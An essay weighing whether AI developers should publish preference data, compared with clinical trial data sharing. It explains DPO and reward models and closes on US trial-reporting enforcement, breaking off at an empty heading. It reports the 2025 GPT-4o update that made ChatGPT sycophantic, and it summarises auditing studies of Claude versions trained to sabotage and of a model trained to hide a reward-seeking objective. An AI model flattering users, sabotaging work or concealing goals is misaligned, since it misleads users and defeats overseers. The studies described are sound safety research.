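# Should AI Developers Disclose the Preference Data That Shapes Model Values? A Comparison with Clinical Trial Data Sharing

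## What preference data and clinical trial data are

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI responses a person or another AI model judged better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these records in large numbers and train their models on them. This training influences how a model talks, what it refuses to do and what it treats as a good answer. Most leading developers keep the records secret, and whether they should publish them is an open question in AI policy. Medicine has faced a similar question about clinical trials, the experiments that test treatments on people. Over some twenty years, drug companies have released a growing part of the data from these trials, often under pressure.

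A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then shape the model's behaviour in further stages, called post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a common order in which the model imitates example answers, then trains on preference data, then practises tasks while a program or another model scores its attempts.

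### A preference record

The record below comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, a published set that includes 40,476 preference records. In this record, a user asked for a JavaScript program that would reverse the order of the words in a sentence, reverse the letters within each word, and then insert each word's first letter between every pair of its letters.

| Field | Content of the sample record |
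|---|---|
| Prompt | The request for the program (in other records, a whole conversation) |
| Chosen response | Response 1, a program that attempts all three steps |
| Rejected response | Response 2, a program that reverses words and letters but inserts nothing |
| Strength of preference | −2, on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better) |
| Individual judgments | −1, −3 and −2, each with a reason of a sentence or two |
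| Annotator details | None |
| Guideline version | None |

The three annotators who judged the responses agreed on which was better but disagreed on how much better it was. One thought that Response 1 still needed work, and another called it a complete solution. In separate comments that NVIDIA collected on each response, one annotator objected that Response 1 inserts the wrong letter, while another read the request differently and called the code fully correct. "Chosen" therefore means only that a response was judged better than the alternative. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training, Nathan Lambert points out that a model can learn from the ranking even when every response in a comparison is wrong.

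The two empty rows matter to anyone who wants to study such data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the paper that accompanies the dataset, reports that more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and gives the share from each country. The United States accounts for 57% in the general-purpose part of the data and under 6% in the multilingual part. The paper also includes the annotator guidelines, the written instructions on what counts as a better response. But the sample record has no field linking a judgment to the annotator's country or, if the guidelines changed during the project, to the version used.

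Published records have also been filtered. NVIDIA asked for three to five judgments per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and averaged them. It dropped a comparison if those three differed by more than two points, or if any annotator had marked both responses as invalid. The sample record, with scores from −1 to −3, was just within the limit. After filtering, the annotators' agreement was 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Wang and colleagues credit the filtering for part of that figure. Anyone measuring how often people disagree about good answers would need the judgments that NVIDIA discarded.

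An annotator's judgment also depends on which responses they saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses picked to express different values, such as religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English clustered so tightly around secular and self-expressive values that they matched only 41% of the human preference scores. If a developer samples four responses to a message about grief and all four are secular, an annotator who would have preferred a religious one cannot record that preference. When the researchers asked a model for four responses that represent diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional response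 rose from 15% to 60%.

They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons for Meta. More than 2,500 of the response sets went to at least ten annotators each, so that people using the data can see where annotators disagreed, and 44% of the judgments include a written explanation. OpenAI has tried a more detailed format, in which participants ranked the responses and then rated six criteria that a response might meet, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also add their own criteria.

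### How the records change a model

Training needs numbers, and a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns comparisons into numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the rewards of two responses A and B fix the chance that a judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Only the gap between the rewards matters, because adding the same amount to both does not change the probability. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

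Nobody observes the rewards directly, so developers estimate them with a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The reward model scores both responses in each preference record, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities as high as possible by minimising their negative logarithms. The penalty on a record is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

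The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this process would push the model towards odd text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β (beta) sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known result about the best solution to this problem:

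trained probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication one rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Researchers call the trained model an "exponential tilt" of the starting model.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give response A or response B, and A's reward is higher by 1. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers A. With β = 0.5, the rule multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1/0.5) = exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds go from even to about 7.4 to 1, so the probability of A rises from 50% to about 88%.

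The trained model in this example gives response A more often than the judges chose it. With β = 1, both rates would be 73%. With β = 0.1, the model would give response B about once in 22,000 attempts, although more than a quarter of judgments favoured it. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model had given A 10% of the time, the same reward and the same β of 0.5 would have raised A only to 45%, and a response it never gave would stay at zero. Two developers could therefore train on identical preference data and get models that behave differently, so an outsider would also need the starting model and the training settings to predict behaviour from the records.

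Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They turned the rule above around, so that it expresses a reward through the model's own probabilities:

reward = β × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a term that is the same for every response to the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. The resulting formula for the annotator's choice depends only on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses before and after training. DPO adjusts the language model directly to make the recorded choices likely under this formula. In the worked example, A went from 50% to 88%, which gives 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5), or 0.28, and B went from 50% to 12%, which gives −0.72. The difference is 1, which matches the reward gap at the start of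 the example. DPO raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and it makes the largest corrections for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Preparing the data for this step can remove much of a record. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, a short program that prepares the HelpSteer3 records for DPO, keeps the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It drops the annotators' reasons and the strength of their preference, so scores of −1 and −3 produce the same pair. If the average preference is zero, the program enters Response 1 as both chosen and rejected, and under the DPO formula such a pair has no effect on the model.

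The mathematics also assumes an idealised picture of human judgment. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that annotators' judgments meet essentially none of the conditions under which a single score can represent a person's preferences, because they drift over time, change with the framing of the question and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A single score also combines many qualities. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) show that if these qualities are statistically independent, the exponent in the tilt is a sum with one term for each quality. Accuracy may contribute a term, and so may length or flattery if annotators tended to pick longer or more flattering responses, whether or not the developer wanted that.

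### Who supplies the judgments

Contract annotators are the traditional source of preference data. A developer hires a specialised vendor, the two agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor recruits and manages the annotators. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first batches mostly help the developer work out what it wants, and much of that data is discarded. NVIDIA used two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience as software engineers for programming questions.

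The choice of vendor may affect the data. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts of "better", while Translated's gave more verdicts close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train their workers differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses more alike. The programming prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones, yet their verdicts follow Scale AI's firmer pattern. This somewhat favors the explanation that training differed, but is not conclusive.

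Preference data also comes from ordinary users. A chatbot may show them two answers side by side and let them pick the better one, or offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on these clicks, and others use them only to compare models. Clicks cost the company almost nothing, but users get no guidelines for judging answers and usually don't give a reason for their choice.

AI models now supply a large share of the preference judgments in open research and an unknown share elsewhere. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset from 2023, took its ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4. Wang and colleagues preferred human judges, partly because GPT-4 picked the better response in only 86% of cases on a standard test and tends to favour its own writing. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 86% figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of current AI judges.

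For *Olmo 3*, the developers built most of their preference pairs without comparing the responses. They took each chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and each rejected response from one about fifty times smaller, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the large model's answer would generally be better. They did this to improve Olmo's reasoning. Further training to imitate the large model's answers had made Olmo worse, whereas training on the contrast between good and weak answers improved it. For the version of Olmo meant for everyday chat, the developers added pairs judged by a GPT model and took steps to counter a bias towards long answers. These records have the same format as human preference data and are used in the same DPO formula, but they contain either a developer's assumption about which model is better or a judgment by another company's model about which answer is better.

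Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgments used to train the latest models. That balance affects what disclosure could reveal. A file of human judgments is evidence about the people who made them and the instructions they followed. If an AI model made the judgments, a few pages containing the model's name and prompt would provide much of the same information as the file.

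### Specifications, guidelines and data

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Some developers call theirs a constitution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's specification as an evolving document of background values and explicit rules that guides training, evaluation and governance. Preference data are one means of getting a model to behave as its specification describes. Annotator guidelines link the two by translating the specification's general principles into instructions for a particular task.

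NVIDIA's guidelines, for example, require annotators to rank responses first by overall helpfulness, then by correctness, then by clarity. Length normally should not affect the ranking directly, but if two responses are equally good, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one. An unwarranted refusal counts against a response. Annotators must skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, so the data leaves out many of the cases where values conflict most sharply.

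Annotators can depart from the guidelines. Wang and colleagues searched the annotators' written reasons for keywords and found that 31% mentioned length. Some of those mentions are legitimate, since padding can make a response less clear and length may break a tie. But someone who had read only the guidelines would hardly have guessed that length comes up so often.

People's judgments can also shape the specification. In 2025 OpenAI gathered the views of more than 1,000 people on model behaviour and compared them with its Model Spec. The views often agreed with the text, and where they did not, the company adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest.

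Lambert calls the path from specification to data to behaviour largely unaudited, because outsiders can read some specifications but can seldom check whether the data followed them. Disclosing preference data would let them check only part of that path. Before preference training, a model learns to imitate example answers, which also carry values. For *Olmo 3*, the developers filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, and preference data would not show that decision.

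### The documents of a clinical trial

In a typical clinical trial, researchers give one group of people a treatment and another group a placebo or an older treatment, then compare the results. The organisation responsible for the trial, often a drug company, is called its sponsor. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, wrote *Discussion Framework for Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2014) to prepare recommendations on data sharing. The framework describes the documents and data that a trial produces.

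The protocol, or trial plan, sets out why the sponsor is running the trial, who may take part, which outcomes the investigators will measure and how they will record harms. A statistical analysis plan adds the exact calculations. The statisticians complete it before they learn which participants received which treatment, so they cannot pick a method because it makes the result look better.

Individual participant data are the row-by-row records of the people in the trial. For example, a nurse takes a blood pressure reading and enters it on a standard form. Staff copy the form into a database, check it for errors and calculate further values, such as the change since the first visit. At the end of the trial, the sponsor locks the database against changes. In a blinded trial, nobody adds the code that shows who received the drug until the database is locked.

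A clinical study report is the full account of one trial that a company gives to a medicines regulator when it seeks approval for a product. It often runs to thousands of pages. Its format follows an international guideline, ICH E3. According to Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues (2012), in *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, the guideline requires the complete protocol, the statistical analysis plan, summary results for all outcomes on benefits and harms, and listings of data on individual patients. The listings need not be in a form that a computer can analyse, so a researcher who has the report may still be unable to rerun the statistics. Trials that nobody intends to submit to a regulator may have no such report.

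Most doctors know a trial only from its journal article, which is a few pages long and draws on a small part of the data. Wieseler and colleagues, who work at the German institute that assesses the benefit of medicines, checked documents from 16 of the institute's assessments for twelve items, including the method of randomisation, the main outcome and the side effects. The clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, and the journal articles on 46%. The institute had reports for only 101 of the 268 studies and articles for 192, so the two figures partly describe different trials. But a gap of 44 percentage points is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

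Several parties hold the data from a clinical trial. Investigators at hospitals have the original patient records. A contract research organisation may collect the data on the sponsor's behalf, and a statistical centre may keep the database. The sponsor has the analysed data and the clinical study report, and the regulator receives the report and any participant data its rules require. The Institute of Medicine notes that a laboratory or statistical centre may hold data that it has no right to release. An annotation vendor, and the developer that buys from it, can be in the same position with preference data. Lambert reports that standard vendor contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

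### How the layers correspond

A trial's protocol and analysis plan exist before the results, so anyone with both can check whether the sponsor followed them. A developer and its vendor refine the instructions while the judgments are coming in. Because the sample record omits the guideline version, readers can't tell which instructions applied. The table pairs the closest equivalents, but the pairing is disputed because preference data may resemble a recipe for making a product more than evidence about a finished one.

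| Layer of a clinical trial | Who holds it | Closest layer for an AI model | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and statistical analysis plan | Sponsor, investigators, regulator | Model specification and annotator guidelines | Developer; the vendor also has the guidelines |
| Published article | Anyone with access to the journal | Technical report on the model | The public, where the developer releases one |
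| Clinical study report | Sponsor and regulator | No standard equivalent; the nearest would be a full account of how the developer collected, filtered and used the data | Developer, if it exists |
| Individual participant data | Sponsor, investigators, statistical centre; sometimes the regulator | Individual preference records | Developer and vendor |

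## Reasons for and against publishing the data behind a model's values

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A new use of user feedback was probably part of the cause, but outsiders could see only the model's behaviour. The case is relevant to most of the arguments for and against disclosure.

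### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that when the company trains model updates with reinforcement learning, it scores each response on several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal affects the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data.

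Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought the clicks had probably increased sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users had liked the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring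 the previous version on Monday.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account that followed on 2 May, comparing it to the report engineers write after an outage. The longer account gives no weights for the signals and no sample of the feedback, so outsiders cannot check the diagnosis.

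Publishing the data might not have prevented this, since OpenAI had all of it and still missed the problem. But an outsider who knew that clicks were about to become a training signal might well have asked for a sycophancy test. OpenAI could have disclosed that change in one paragraph, without publishing the clicks or the private conversations behind them.

### What the medical case rests on

The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015) sets out four principles. Data sharing should maximise the benefits of trials while minimising the risks of sharing, respect the participants, increase public trust, and treat everyone involved fairly. These principles can conflict, so the committee also asked who the benefits of trial data belong to. It decided that they belong mainly to the public, in the form of valid knowledge and better care, rather than to the people and companies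 that paid for the trial and ran it. It also wrote that full openness does not serve the public good if it brings more risk than benefit.

Sharing clinical trial data has allowed researchers to show that some widely used treatments were ineffective or unsafe. It can also keep researchers from repeating a trial and exposing new participants to a treatment that somebody already knows to be harmful. The first benefit applies partly to AI, since an outsider might find a fault in preference data but would still have to show that the fault affected the model. The second hardly applies, because repeating a test on a chatbot usually puts nobody at risk.

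The principle of public trust applies better to preference data. The committee distinguished between trust in how researchers produce the data and trust that the reported findings match the data. A developer that publishes a specification and says that human judgments shaped its model asks for both kinds of trust.

### Whose judgments, and under which rules

One argument for disclosure concerns legitimacy. A widely used model answers questions on which people disagree, and any answer, including a refusal, favours some views over others. If the judgments of a few thousand annotators helped shape the model's answers, the people affected may reasonably ask who the annotators were and what instructions they followed.

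People want different things from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 written answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness, requested by 49%, was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for, and they disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. Some respondents also requested safety restrictions, while others objected to them. The respondents were all English-speaking online workers. They wrote about 40 words each, so the percentages reflect what came to mind first and probably understate how many people would endorse a value if asked about it directly.

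A second argument for publishing the data is that outsiders cannot otherwise hold a developer to its specification, which is a public commitment. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares annotators to judges, because both apply broad principles to particular cases and need discretion when the principles conflict or give no guidance. Courts control that discretion through precedent and review, but annotation has few such safeguards.

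To measure annotators' discretion, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and respecting human rights, and had GPT-4o judge which of two responses each principle favoured. They compared these judgments with human choices in a public dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. When some principles favoured one response and none favoured the other, the annotators still chose the other 28.9% of the time. This suggests that a list of sensible principles is an imperfect guide to what annotators choose. It does not show that they disobeyed their instructions, because the researchers had borrowed the principles from another project and GPT-4o may have misread some of them.

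The GPT-4o episode supports the accountability argument more directly. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy while a new training signal was probably encouraging it. People who had read only the specification would have expected the model to avoid sycophancy, which it did not.

Opponents can reply to the legitimacy argument that knowing who the annotators were gives nobody a say in what they decide, though people need that information before they can object, choose another product or ask for regulation. A better reply is that a summary would be enough. The number of annotators, their countries, how they were recruited and their guidelines would answer most of the question without releasing any preference records. A summary is less able to satisfy the accountability argument, because the developer writes it. Opponents can answer that argument by suggesting that people compare the specification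 with what the model does.

### Whether testing the model is enough

A model affects people through its behaviour. Anyone with access can test that behaviour by sending the model thousands of prompts, whereas learning what a drug does may take years and put patients at risk. Tests of a model also examine the finished product, after every stage of training, while preference data come from one stage.

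Anthropic has some evidence that auditors can identify a harmful model from its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor, helped by an automated testing agent, classified all five correctly. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the automated agent alone identified only one of the three.

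*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an earlier experiment in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it, and to conceal this when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its internals and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

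This is evidence against relying on behaviour alone, but only weak evidence for publishing preference data. The three teams succeeded by finding a small set of invented documents in the training data that described faults in reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. These documents were not preference records, and they stated the faults explicitly, which real preference records rarely do. Marks and colleagues warn that this may have made the task unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data. The study also had only four teams, which differed in size and background, so it cannot show how much each kind of access helped.

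The GPT-4o update had no hidden behaviour, but testing still failed because OpenAI had no test for the relevant behaviour. Knowing the training data helps testers decide what to test for and, after a failure, helps explain the cause. Behavioural testing is probably the better way to check a model for a known fault, but it is a poor substitute for disclosure when nobody knows which fault to look for.

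### How much of a model's values the data contain

Another objection is that preference data explain too little. The result also depends on the starting model, both for the model being trained and for the reward model, which itself starts out as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the researchers looked for the single word that each scored highest as the greatest thing ever, it was "Love" for the reward model built on Google's Gemma and "Freedom" for the one built on Meta's Llama.

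Christian and colleagues then trained small reward models of their own. The difference between Gemma and Llama shrank as they added data, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. A third model family, Qwen, still differed from the other two even with that much data. An outsider with only the preference data could not have predicted these results.

The stage in which a model imitates example answers may matter even more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of several small models on topics such as immigration and abortion during training. Imitating one set of chat logs raised a Llama model's average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. Imitating a different dataset barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

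Bhatia and colleagues then trained models on UltraFeedback, the public set of AI judgments, and concluded that ordinary preference data do little to change a model's values. The chosen and rejected responses usually took similar stances, so the model could learn little from the difference between them. Their conclusion may understate the effect, since direct preference optimisation lowered the probability of a neutral answer by 10 to 13 points on abortion, immigration and climate change in their results. Preference training could reshape the model's values when they built pairs of responses with opposing stances.

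The effect of preference data depends partly on how much the chosen and rejected responses differ in the values they express, and only someone with the data can measure that. A developer therefore cannot expect outsiders to accept that its preference data are unimportant while keeping them secret. But the objection that these data are unimportant does count against a rule that covers them alone, because developers could comply and shape values more through example answers, AI feedback or later reinforcement learning, which outsiders would not see.

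The amount of data is a smaller problem. At one a minute, reading the 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected would take almost 3,900 hours, or about two years of full-time work. But researchers can sample the records or sort them by computer, as Buyl and colleagues did. Few patients could read a clinical trial's database either, but patients still benefit when specialists read it.

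Readers of published preference data may struggle to tell whose values it contains, because some of the answers may not reflect anyone's values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Others form an opinion on the spot and would give a different one if the wording changed. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

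Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat some questions in later sessions, vary the wording and randomise the order of the responses. If a developer did none of this, publishing the data cannot make up for the missing checks, but it would let others see that they were skipped.

### What developers owe to annotators

Participants in a clinical trial accept inconvenience and risk. The trial's protocol, not their own doctor's judgment, determines their treatment, and some turn out to have received the worse option. In the Institute of Medicine's view, withholding the data wastes part of their contribution, because sharing the data would produce more knowledge. This is an argument from reciprocity, because people who took a risk for the public good can fairly expect the public to get the full benefit.

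Annotators also contribute to something that matters to the public, since their choices may affect the answers that millions of people receive. But they are paid and usually face no physical risk, and most paid workers are not entitled to have their employer publish what they produce. The reciprocity argument is therefore much weaker for annotators. Lambert's Interconnects essay *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research* describes how his team at the AI company Hugging Face bought preference data that it hoped to publish. The team did not fully know the workers' pay and conditions, and asked for annotators in the United States as a partial safeguard. Reciprocity may instead support a rule that developers must report pay and working conditions, which might benefit annotators more than the release of their judgments.

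Respect for annotators can also count against publication. The Institute of Medicine notes that researchers running existing trials may never have discussed wider sharing with the participants. Similarly, annotators who judged answers about religion or abortion for a private client may not have agreed to let strangers study their choices. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are even less likely to have agreed. Removing names would help, but it raises privacy problems of its own.

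### Selective quotation and political pressure

Published preference data would be easy to misuse. The chosen response in a pair can be offensive or false if the rejected one was worse, and anyone searching 200,000 pairs for an embarrassing example will probably find one. A politician or journalist could quote the chosen response without the rejected one and accuse the developer of training its model to say such things.

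The Institute of Medicine had a similar worry about clinical trial data. Suppose analysts check a drug for 100 side effects, none of which it causes, using the common 5% threshold for statistical significance. On average, about five of the checks will raise a false alarm. If the press reports these, patients may avoid a useful treatment, and later corrections may not undo the damage. Researchers on PLATO, a trial of an anti-clotting drug, documented how much work it took to answer re-analyses they considered invalid. With preference data, a critic could do similar damage by quoting one record out of context, without any statistical analysis.

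The pressure could also change the data. Annotators who expect hostile readers may choose the blandest response on any political subject, and developers may tell them to skip such subjects. The Institute of Medicine, by contrast, expected that researchers might work more carefully if they knew others would use their data. Publication might plausibly affect annotators in both ways, making them more careful about facts but more timid about politics.

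Secrecy does not remove political pressure. A government that wants a model to favour its views can press the developer in private, and if the guidelines and data are secret, nobody outside can compare the versions from before and after. The Institute of Medicine's remedy for misuse was to set clear criteria for access and hold the people who request data to account, rather than have companies withhold the data. Political pressure is a good reason not to put every raw record on the open web, but a much weaker reason to withhold guidelines and summary figures. Developers also worry that competitors would benefit from their work, a concern that depends largely on trade secret law.

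### Why developers ask annotators

The arguments so far treat all annotators alike, but developers ask for their judgments for different reasons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training with a reward model built on human judgments.) Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a small representative body whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow.

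Coyne uses the distinction to advise developers on how to choose, instruct and check annotators. The distinction also affects what outsiders would need to see, as the table shows.

| Role of annotators | Why their judgment counts | What outsiders would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | It matches what the developer would have decided | The guidelines, the developer's own sample answers, and the rules for removing annotators who disagree with them |
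| Evidence about facts | The annotators know the subject | Their qualifications, and how often they agree or make mistakes |
| Evidence about a community's views | The annotators belong to the community or understand it | The sampling method and the full spread of judgments, including disagreements |
| Authority | They represent the public, and the developer has agreed to follow them | The selection method, the voting rule, and each case in which the developer overruled them |

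Coyne's main example of the first role is OpenAI's early work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were training the model to match their own preferences, and when they recruited annotators they favoured those who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. These annotators were not asked to represent the public, so it would be a mistake to criticise them for not doing so. They were applying the company's values, and publishing its guidelines would reveal most of those. But if annotators have authority, publishing the guidelines is not enough, because their individual votes decide the outcome.

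Coyne argues that the right role for annotators depends on the question. A company may decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds cheerful or formal, since it owns the product and has an interest in how it speaks. Questions about the dose of a medicine need evidence from people who know the facts, and questions about offensive language need evidence of what a community thinks. Coyne favours giving representative annotators authority over politically disputed matters, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. If that is right, the case for disclosure within a single dataset is weakest for records about tone and strongest for records about political controversy, where publication would also expose annotators to the most pressure.

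Developers can also misdescribe the role of annotators. Coyne warns of companies that present their annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control over the results. Such a company can appear to share responsibility for its model's harms while retaining most of it. By contrast, after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, which treats feedback as evidence for the company to assess rather than a decision it must follow.

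Publishing the final dataset would not always expose a false description. If a developer dismisses annotators who disagree with it and deletes their judgments, the remaining records will make it look as if the annotators happened to agree. To detect this, outsiders would also need to know whom the developer removed and why.

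## How medicine made trial disclosure compulsory

Governments have made clinical trial disclosure compulsory in two ways. One is to require sponsors to post a summary of each trial's results on a public register. The other is to have a medicines regulator publish the documents companies submit when they apply for approval. The United States relies mainly on a register, Canada on its regulator, and the European Union on both.

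A register works only if thousands of sponsors obey the law, and many do not. A regulator that publishes from its own files avoids this problem, but it has files only on treatments that a company wants to sell, and it needs staff to prepare the files for release.

| Rule | Trigger | What becomes public | Timing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US FDA Amendments Act, 2007 | A trial of a regulated product, after the earliest phase of testing | Summary results, protocol, statistical analysis plan | One year after the last data on the main outcome | Public notices, fines, loss of federal grants |
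| European Medicines Agency, release on request, 2010 | A request from anyone | Documents the agency holds, including clinical study reports | Weeks to years after the request | The requester can appeal against a refusal |
| European Medicines Agency, Policy 0070, 2015 | An application for EU-wide approval | Clinical study reports, summaries and an overview | About two months after the decision on approval | The agency already has the documents |
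| Health Canada, 2019 | A final decision on a drug or device | Similar documents | After the decision | The regulator already has the documents |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation, 2022 | A trial in the EU | Summary results, a version for laypeople and, if the medicine wins approval, the study report | One year after the trial ends, for the summaries | National regulators can impose fines |

### The American register

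The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, and later to post the results there. It covers trials of FDA-regulated medicines and medical devices that have a link to the United States. Phase 1 trials, the first small tests of a drug in people, are exempt, and so are early feasibility tests of devices.

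The government did not issue the detailed rule for this duty until September 2016. Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information in Drug Submissions and Medical Device Applications* (2017), which compares foreign practice with Canada's, says the rule set deadlines for summary results and added the full protocol and statistical analysis plan to what must be disclosed. Its account of the requirements includes neither the clinical study report nor individual participant data. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an online tracker from the University of Oxford, dates the law's practical effect to trials with results due after January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed the Act.

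The FDA's web page on penalties, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, describes how the agency enforces the rules in steps. The FDA first sends a pre-notice, a letter asking the sponsor to correct a possible violation. It then reviews the trial again and, if it finds a violation, can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that does not correct the violation within 30 days may be fined, and the agency can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, puts the fine at up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, adds that a sponsor that still does not comply after a notice risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day. A further year of noncompliance could therefore cost about $3.65 million. Sponsors can also lose federal research grants.

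Many results are still missing. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not passed a quality check. It also announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register (FDA, 2026). TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5% in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). A 2020 study, quoted in Fagan's *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, found that 41% of trials had reported within a year and 64% had reported at all. Reporting has probably improved since then, but the figures cover different sets of trials, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

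The FDA has used its powers sparingly. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* describes an investigation that obtained 58 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2021. The agency sent its first formal notice that month, to Acceleron Pharma. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports totals of 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices by April 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex. TranspariMED writes that the FDA has never imposed a fine.

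### Why enforcement is rare

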